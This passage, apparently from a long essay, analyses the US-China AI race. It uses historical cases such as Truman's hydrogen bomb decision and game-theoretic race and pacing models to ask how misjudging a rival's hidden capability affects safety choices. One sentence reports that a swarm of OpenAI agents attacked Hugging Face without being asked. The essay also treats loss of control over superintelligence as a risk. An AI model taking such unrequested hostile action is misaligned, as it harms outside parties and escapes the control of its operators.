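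| DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models | OpenAI's review of its own evidence | Not in the original claim | An audit of both companies' records | OpenAI |
| China will match Mythos by the end of 2026 | A founder of a leading Chinese developer | Yes, with a date | No such model by then, unless China hides it | Zhipu |

A claim that fails the third check deserves the most suspicion. If the speaker treats the absence of evidence as a sign of good concealment, as the Air Force did with the blank areas on its maps, nothing short of a complete search can change their mind. A useful reply is to ask how probable they think the claim is and what observation would lower that estimate. The speaker may be unable to reveal a secret source, but anyone with an honest estimate should be able to answer both questions.

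The same checks apply to people who say China is far behind. Supporters of pacing gain if the American lead looks long, and companies that want to sell chips to China gain if their customers look harmless. A reader who tests only the alarming claims applies the double standard on Kaufmann's list in reverse.

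## The argument that if we do not build it, they will

Warnings about a rival's strength usually come with a recommendation. In an arms race it is often that the rival will build the weapon whatever we do, so we had better build it first. American officials used this argument for the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and opponents of slowing AI use it now. It normally relies on four premises:

1. The rival can build it.
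2. Our restraint would not delay the rival.
3. Losing the race would be worse than the danger both sides share by racing.
4. We could not verify that the rival was holding back too.

The first premise needs evidence about the rival's materials, money and skills. This premise is often the easiest to support, but a country that can build something may not be trying to. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. According to Mateusz, who wrote about the AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China's government sought a decisive advantage this way.

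The second premise needs evidence about how our progress affects the rival's. Our work can speed the rival up by giving it techniques to copy or a reason to hurry. By ChinaTalk's estimate, copying alone saves China about seven months.

The third premise needs a probability for each danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control of the system and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If it assumed the worst about China, it would replace the 20% with 100%, and the same reasoning could justify accepting a 90% chance of losing control.

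The fourth premise needs evidence about what outsiders could detect and how early. Governments may also refuse inspections that would work. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose information that threatens the inspected state's security.

### Truman's question

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence urged Washington to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, consulted its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members who met that October opposed a crash programme, although they thought a determined effort would probably produce the weapon within five years.

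Six of them wrote that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. They answered the argument about the Russians by saying that an American project would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, America's atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They rejected the third premise because they did not think coming second would be a disaster. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They challenged the fourth premise by proposing that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and by saying that outsiders could probably detect the tests a violator would need.

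The military chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met three advisers, including David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had serious doubts. By the participants' accounts, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When his advisers said yes, he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. The meeting took about seven minutes, and Truman's question covered only the argument's first premise, that the rival could build the weapon.

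Truman's advisers were guessing, since the Americans did not yet know how to make a hydrogen bomb. The design Teller favoured at the time turned out not to work, and he and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951. But the guess was correct, and Soviet physicists had started on the problem before Truman's decision. The Americans tested their first full-scale device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 they tested a true hydrogen bomb.

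Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This supports the second premise. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited anyway, because it could have answered the Soviet test of 1953 with its own hydrogen bomb soon enough, and its atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Both men could be right, in which case Truman correctly expected the Soviets to build the weapon but was wrong to think he had no choice.

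### A game with two choices

Suppose two countries each choose whether to pause or race without seeing the other's choice. The invented numbers below are our payoffs, and the rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 100 | 20 |
| We race | 90 | 50 |

Both countries do best if both pause, because they avoid the danger that racing creates for everyone. The worst result is to pause alone. If *q* is the chance that the rival secretly races, our expected payoffs are:

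Pausing: 100 × (1 − *q*) + 20 × *q* = 100 − 80*q*

Racing: 90 × (1 − *q*) + 50 × *q* = 90 − 40*q*

Racing leaves us 10 points worse off if the rival is honest and 30 points better off if it is cheating, so pausing is better only if *q*, the probability that the rival is cheating, is below 25%.

A planner who uses a worst-case rule compares only the worst outcome of each choice, 20 for pausing and 50 for racing, and so races. That is the same as setting *q* at 100%. If the true chance of cheating is 1%, pausing has an expected value of 99.2 and racing 89.6, so following the rule loses almost 10 points. The loss is much larger if the rival follows the same rule, because both then race and get 50 when both could have had 100 by pausing.

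If the payoff for racing alone rises from 90 to 110, racing is worth 110 − 60*q*, which is more than pausing for any *q*. Even if inspectors proved that the rival had nothing hidden and had paused, we would still race, because we would rather win than have both sides stop.

Game theorists call the first version, with 90, a *trust dilemma* and the second, with 110, a *prisoner's dilemma*. Better intelligence about China could change the decision only in the trust dilemma. Someone who says "we would pause if we could be sure China had" is describing a trust dilemma, and should be able to say how confident they would need to be.

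Racing is the best choice in the second version only if our decision has no effect on the rival's, which is the second premise. Suppose the rival can see what we do, and has a 60% chance of racing if we race but only a 10% chance if we pause. Racing is then worth 110 − 60 × 0.6 = 74 and pausing 100 − 80 × 0.1 = 92. So the prisoner's dilemma doesn't justify racing when the rival is watching and willing to reciprocate, though if Sakharov was right, Stalin was not willing to.

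### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments convinced him AI companies should slow down. AI had been helping to build its successors since the summer, which made progress much faster, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

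He also wrote, in a sentence Qian quotes, that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". With a lead of six or seven months, America could not take an extra year or two unless China slowed as well. He proposes coordinating with China and also wants export controls to widen the lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* argues that there is a tension in asking the United States both to slow down and to pull further ahead.

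The answer to Qian's question of how far ahead would be far enough depends on the slowdown. A lead is large enough if it covers the months America would lose to China plus a reserve for any capabilities China may be hiding. For example, if America delayed its progress by three months, China kept its full speed and planners wanted two months in reserve, they would need a five-month lead. If China instead moved at half speed because it had fewer new American models to learn from, they would need only three and a half months.

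By this measure America's lead is already long enough to allow some of the proposed delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that in his group's modelling this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These medians are very uncertain, but they are shorter than the present lead. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would cause a delay of two to four weeks if the company kept it up.

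Lifland thinks such measures are far too small. He believes making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead will last, so an international agreement is likely to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Even then, someone would have to judge how close America was to losing.

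In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that months are the wrong measure of America's lead. He estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China put half its compute into research, America could match that and still have about 17 times as much as China left for running AI in its economy and armed forces. He also thinks that America might lose little time overall by keeping a steadier pace, since safety failures had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Anthropic likewise calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says that democracies hold a substantial lead in it, but concludes that they must not squander it.

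Parrack's measure also limits what a worst-case planner can assume. Even the earlier upper estimate for China, 5.1 million H100-equivalents, is only about a third of what American cloud companies hold. But Parrack concedes that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or research secrets overnight, and he wants American companies to use the time it gives them to improve their security.

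In his second essay Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. In the game, this is the question of whether both sides pausing is worth more than racing alone. Amodei also opposes a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes it can be built safely, which suggests he might decline even a verified one. If so, his disagreement with people like Lifland isn't mainly about China.

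### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the two main assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, in three ways.

The first is war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then America would have no Chinese project to race against. America might keep its project secret, which they think is nearly impossible. Or China might believe it could win, but then the race would be too close for either side to have time for safety. China might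 be able to steal the technology instead of attacking, but America would then lose its lead.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires extremely fast progress, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress, and that this speed leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. The third is that whoever controlled such a system could also dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

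They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (These are the payoffs if the second country's number comes first in each pair in their table. Read the other way, holding back would always be best.) A country should then hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that the other is racing:

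10 × (1 − *q*) > 2 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q*, so *q* < 8/9

This is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. The threshold is so much higher than 25% because they value winning alone only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. A reader who thinks the winner would probably keep control of its AI will not accept that valuation.

The argument about war seems plausible but untested. Neither superpower attacked the other's hydrogen bomb project, but the hydrogen bomb did not threaten to make retaliation impossible, whereas the paper assumes superintelligence would. The argument about democracy fits the rest of the paper less well, because a state that cares above all about survival could survive as a dictatorship. The danger to democracy therefore weakens the moral case for an American victory more than it changes the payoffs.

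Katzke and Futerman are also confident that outsiders would notice a superintelligence project from its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers. If so, a secret Chinese project is unlikely too, and much of the fear behind the fourth premise disappears. Outsiders probably would notice a project with millions of chips, but it is less certain that they would notice the secret 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. Katzke and Futerman accept that distributed training or much more efficient methods would make control harder.

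### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model to work out how bad an AI disaster would have to be before two self-interested states stopped racing. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses and works with maximum safety, which the model treats as no risk at all. A state that pauses can still win, but a racing rival gains a speed advantage. A safe victory is worth 1, and a disaster costs both states *C*. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Each state's expected payoff is:

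P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Here *s* is the chance that the state's own victory is safe, and *r* is the chance that the rival's is. Both are 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for one that pauses. Technological uncertainty is σ. The higher it is, the less a lead or extra speed determines who wins.

Four situations can result. In *Preemption* both states race. In *Trust* each state would rather they both pause but fears the other will cheat. In *Subversion* the leader pauses and the laggard races, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause even without trusting each other. Preemption resembles the two-by-two game with 110 in it, and Trust resembles the one with 90.

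The formulas in the paper's appendix also give information about the size of the lead. The table uses winner-takes-all stakes (*W* = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Value of *C* above which both can agree to pause | Value of *C* above which the leader pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
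| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 0 |

A larger lead makes the leader much more willing to pause alone, as Amodei's argument suggests. But it makes a mutual pause harder, because the laggard is likely to lose if both pause and so has more reason to gamble on racing. Someone who wants an agreement with China therefore cannot assume that a bigger American lead is always better. The New Indian Express, which calls Amodei's first essay "a Subversion document", makes the related point that in this model the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of disaster, and having fewer chips does not have that effect.

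Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of disaster is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence is American or British. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned of catastrophic risks, but its signature reveals little about what its leaders would give up to reduce those risks. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

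The model also assumes that pausing is perfectly safe, which tilts the result towards pausing. If a paused project still had a 5% risk of disaster, and its rival's speed advantage shrank in proportion, the 1.6 in the table would rise to about 2. The model leaves out uncertainty about who is ahead, which hidden capability creates. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

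### Replies from supporters of racing

People who favour racing mostly dispute the payoffs or say that China will not stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a moratorium by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan is good evidence that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but it doesn't establish that Alibaba would continue if Beijing agreed to a pause, or that it could keep the same pace without American models to learn from.

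Others say that winning matters more than anything else. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees. In the moratorium model, this view puts *W* at its maximum. If *W* were 0.7, two equal states could agree to pause once *C* passed about 0.8, half the level they need when the winner takes everything. But the claim needs evidence, and Mateusz doubts that even a large lead would let the US impose its will on China, because the US lost or abandoned wars against much weaker opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. If he is right, a race might end in a standoff like the nuclear one.

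Some people who want faster AI development can accept everything in *The Manhattan Trap* without changing their position, because they don't expect superintelligence and simply want American companies to have better products and American forces to have better tools. Katzke and Futerman agree that this is a different goal and say it does not require a race to superintelligence. In practice the two goals are hard to separate, since the same companies, chips and models serve both. Ordinary AI also pays for itself along the way, which makes racing more attractive than it would be if the only prize came at the end.

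The strongest reply may concern verification. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where others could detect them, but not underground, where detection was much harder. Fermi and Rabi could likewise rely on radioactive debris to reveal a violation. An AI agreement modelled on the 1963 treaty, which The New Indian Express compares with Amodei's plan, could cover the largest computing sites, but it would need inspectors inside them.

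## What race models say about misjudging a rival

Unless inspectors can look inside a rival's data centres, each side has to decide how carefully to develop AI using its own estimate of how close the rival is. Game theorists study this decision with *race models*, in which competitors trade safety for a better chance of being first. These models rarely include mistaken estimates, but their formulas can be used to calculate the effects of a mistake.

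### How careful a leader can afford to be

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has some capability and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

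Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, it does not care which team wins safely, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know the gap between their capabilities. The laggard can win only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the gap. If it wins that way, its expected payoff is that lower safety level. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety level. The laggard has no reason to prefer either option when

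leader's safety − gap = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

which simplifies to

leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity

with a maximum of 1. This matches the formula in the paper, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the same rule.

If enmity is 0.5 and the capability gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. The laggard chooses 0.4, which makes the two performances equal, and the model breaks ties in favor of the more capable team. Neither team can do better by changing its choice. The laggard expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from losing, and to win it would need a safety level below 0.4, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.4. If the leader chose a higher safety level, it would lose, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

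A team that goes from no precautions to complete precautions gives up one unit of capability, so a gap of 0.4 is 40% of that loss. If complete precautions took 15 months, a leader with that gap would be six months ahead.

### What an underestimated lead costs

Suppose the leader fears that its rival is hiding a better model and assumes a gap of 0.1 when the true gap is still 0.4. It chooses a safety level of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. It still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%.

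In equilibrium, each team makes the best response to what the other actually does. The leader in this example instead responds to a mistaken belief about its rival, so the outcome is not an equilibrium of the model. The table shows several such mistakes, assuming that the laggard knows the true gap and expects the leader to know it too.

| Gap the leader assumes (true gap 0.4) | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
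|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Leader | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Laggard | 60% | 0.2 |

Overestimating the lead by 0.1 costs the leader as much as underestimating it by 0.3, because a leader that is slightly too confident loses the race outright. That is a good argument for a modest safety margin. It does not justify planning on the smallest gap one can imagine. If the gap is either 0.4 or 0.1, a leader that cares only about its expected payoff should choose the lower safety level of 0.2 only if it thinks the small gap is at least 80% likely. If the small gap has a 5% chance, choosing 0.8 gives a 23.5% chance of disaster, compared with 80% for choosing 0.2. (A laggard that knew the leader was unsure might behave differently, which this calculation ignores.)

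Worst-case assumptions about the rival's attitude reduce safety further. The laggard's enmity limits how much safety the leader chooses, because it determines whether the laggard would rather gamble than lose. A leader that correctly estimates the gap at 0.4 but assumes an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it also assumes a gap of 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

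Bova and colleagues analyse a *windfall clause*, an agreement that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. This makes losing less painful, which lowers the effective enmity. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams consider this spending 20% as bad as a disaster. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. A leader that wrongly assumed a gap of 0.1 would then choose a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2. The agreement would limit the damage from a bad estimate, but it would not improve the estimate, and rival states would find it harder to enforce than companies would.

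### When knowing more raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all teams' capabilities. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε* ÷ *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times enmity. With *n* teams, it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk. The expected gain and the added risk balance when safety equals *µ* ÷ (enmity × *n*), again with a maximum of 1.

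The formulas for all three situations give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is never highest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because no team can tell whether it is close enough for cutting corners to help it win. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks, so a reckless winner is likely only when every team is weak. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader could lose by being careful.

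Investigating a rival can still reduce the danger. Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible gaps and assume that teams' beliefs are always correct, even when vague, so their result does not cover a leader that wrongly believes its rival is close. Learning the truth would make that leader safer. In the worked example, accurate information would reduce the chance of disaster by 60 percentage points.

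### When luck matters

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest performance always wins, which is a strong assumption for research. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise the model to two states and add luck. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is *decisiveness*. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, and as *m* grows the outcome approaches Armstrong's certainty. If two states are tied and one cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when *m* is 2, and to 88% when *m* is 20. Cutting corners is therefore much more tempting in a decisive race.

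They compare the same three information conditions and find that, under public information, states that discover a large gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. At low decisiveness the first effect is larger, because even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so public information is safer than private information. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, the danger from close races can outweigh this benefit. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, the riskier condition changes from private to public information at *m* = 6.

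Armstrong's finding that information can be dangerous is therefore most relevant to the last stage of a race, when everyone knows what it takes to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent more to finish sooner. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that states have more reason to pause when they are less certain what winning requires.

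It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Developers can predict fairly well how more compute will improve a model, which suggests high decisiveness, but nobody knows what superintelligence would require. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that believing hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk unnecessarily. They also suggest that future work consider whether a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

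Their historical example of private information is the missile gap of the 1950s. They argue that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up. This is plausible, but the case doesn't quite fit the model. In the model, a state with private information doesn't know its rival's capability but knows the correct range of possibilities, whereas the US Air Force was wrong about the range.

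When the loser of a race also runs dangerous tests, as rival AI companies do now, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and both contribute equally to the risk, safety levels in the model are 45% lower than in a race where only the winner's precautions matter.

### Laggards who gamble

A state that knows it is behind might give up or take a desperate risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when a state will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on winning with a risky version. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it no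 longer needs to gamble.

A leader that overestimates its rival may therefore behave like a desperate laggard. If Washington believed that China had a secret model slightly better than any American one, and thought losing would be terrible, it would see itself as the capable, hostile laggard that takes the greatest risks. Widening a real lead might persuade the laggard to give up, or it might lead a rival that had expected to catch up to gamble.

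This behaviour has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after a competitor had done so, and that their position in the race also affected their choices. It concluded that unsafe development was attractive when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only suggestive of how governments would behave.

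### Racing and pacing over time

In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, each side chooses a safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other. They wrote the paper with Amodei's pacing proposal in mind, and they think it may also apply to competition between America and China.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed, *g*, that is slower than racing. The level they have reached is the *safety threshold*. A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced company is at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits could happen at any time. The rate at which disasters occur, the *hazard*, stays the same or rises as the more advanced company moves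 further above the threshold. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, *β*.

The result depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The extra profit growth when both companies race outweighs the danger.
- If it is between that and (1 − *g*) × *α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
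- If it is higher still, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because even a company whose rival never slows down gains by slowing briefly.

When the hazard changes with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, so it helps pacing.

A company's beliefs about its rival matter most in the middle range, which resembles the trust dilemma in the earlier game with two choices. One of their examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A company with a small lead gets 0.345 by racing. If it slows down until its rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, and the same formulas give it about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing too. Slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance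 that the rival will reciprocate. A leader that assumes the worst would avoid a loss of about 1.5% and give up a possible gain of about 7%.

These figures come from parameters that Fudenberg and Koh chose to illustrate the model, and they depend on the leader seeing immediately whether the rival has slowed.

### Why a longer deployment lag makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that companies can see each other's progress immediately. A new model stays internal for a fixed deployment lag before the rival can see it. Both companies begin by pacing, and each plans to race if it discovers that the other has cheated.

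A company that secretly races gains 1 − *g* on its rival for each unit of time until the rival notices, where *g* is the speed of safe development relative to racing. If *g* is one half, a cheater gets two months ahead when the rival takes four months to notice, and three and a half months ahead when it takes seven. In public examples, this lag has ranged from about two to seven months. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but it cannot close the gap because both companies are then moving at full speed.

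When the hazard is low, pacing fails whatever the lag, and when it is high enough, pacing survives any lag. In the middle range there is a longest lag at which pacing can last. To see how this works, take the parameters from the previous example and a constant hazard of 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.4. Secretly racing with a lag of *L* is worth

(1 − *x*) ÷ 2.4 + *x* ÷ 2.9, where *x* = exp(−2.4 × *L*)

This rises from 0.345 when there is no lag towards 0.417 when the lag is very long. It passes 0.4 at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing cannot last with any longer lag. The time unit is arbitrary, but the limit changes a lot with the hazard:

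| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The lag can do harm even if nobody cheats, because the opportunity to cheat is enough to make pacing unstable. Misjudging the lag has a similar effect, since a company that overestimates how long its rival can hide models may wrongly conclude that pacing is hopeless. American companies seem to keep models in-house for longer than Chinese ones, so China has at least as much reason to worry about this as America does.

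Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an *embedded evaluator*, an outside organisation that tracks a company's unreleased models. Armstrong's warning concerns a different kind of information. In his model, teams learn how close they are and can only respond by cutting safety, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies learn whether the other is keeping its side of the bargain and can respond by keeping or abandoning theirs. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company was pacing without disclosing exactly how capable its models were. That would provide most of the benefit with less of the danger, although a rival that got such reports for long enough could probably work out much of what was withheld.

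### Doubting that the rival will ever stop

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), deals more directly with pessimism about the rival. It assumes that a company that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes only from pushing the frontier further. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then want to stop too.

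If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and a disaster is certain. They then add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops whatever happens. In a simplified version, in which two sensible companies would always want to stop together, the outcome depends on how much each trusts the other to be sensible:

- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
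- With intermediate trust, the companies may stop immediately or race until disaster.
- With high trust, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever.

A planner who assumes the worst about the rival's intentions in effect assumes the rival is certainly the crazy type. In this model, if both sides plan that way, disaster is certain even if both are sensible.

Better monitoring does not always help at intermediate levels of trust. A company that can quickly find out that its rival has stopped may wait for that news instead of stopping first, and if both wait, neither stops. Making monitoring even faster solves this problem, because a company that stops first can then expect its rival to follow almost at once.

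### What the models assume about beliefs

The players in all these models may be uncertain, but they are not systematically wrong. The teams in Armstrong's model and the states in Emery-Xu's know the true range of capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, both companies know the hazard, the speed of safety progress and the length of the lag. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in their introduction that overestimating a rival may raise the risk, but states in their model cannot make that mistake. The worked example above had to add it as an extra assumption. The players can also assign a precise probability to each thing they are unsure of, which planners facing a secret programme often cannot do.

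The models also omit things that would affect a real estimate of hidden capability. In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, capabilities are fixed from the start, so the leader's work cannot speed up the laggard as American AI models help Chinese developers. Players in these two models cannot spy, bluff or choose to disclose anything, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure and espionage as subjects for further research. Each state or company is also a single decision-maker, so the models leave out the influence an air force or chip company could have on its estimates.

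Finally, the players can learn little from each other's mistakes. In the worked example, the laggard might notice that the leader had cut its safety level to 0.2 despite a comfortable lead. A real government might take this as a sign of hostility, but the laggard in Armstrong's model cannot, because it already knows how hostile the leader is.

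## Pessimistic beliefs in contests and races

A planner may have no single probability for a suspected secret AI programme, because few past cases resemble it and analysts disagree about it. Economists call this *ambiguity*, as opposed to *risk*, where the probabilities are known. Their best-known rule for choosing under ambiguity formalises the worst-case assumption. But in economic models of contests, players who fear a strong rival often spend less, whereas people who fear a hidden Chinese lead usually want to spend more.

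### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg worked on this problem around 1960, when he was a strategic analyst at RAND and advised the Pentagon on nuclear deterrence (Moscati 2024, *Ellsberg 1961*). His thought experiment uses two urns, each holding 100 balls. Urn A has 50 black balls and 50 red ones, while Urn B has black and red balls in an unknown ratio. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if the ball is that colour.

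Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than urn B. No probabilities can explain this, because someone who prefers urn A for bets on either colour seems to think that fewer than half the balls in urn B are black and also that fewer than half are red.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) thought such people were behaving sensibly. He wrote that, "without actually expecting the worst", they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, which is much milder than treating the worst case as certain.

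### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that a person in this position considers a whole set of probabilities, which they call *C*. The person works out an action's expected result under every probability in the set and judges the action by the lowest:

value of an action = minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of the action's expected utility under *p*

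The person then picks the action with the highest worst-case value, which is why economists call this the *maxmin rule*. EconPort, an economics teaching site, describes another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A $100 bet on red is worth $33 on average. The same bet on black could be worth anything from nothing to $67, so a player following the rule values it at nothing and bets on red.

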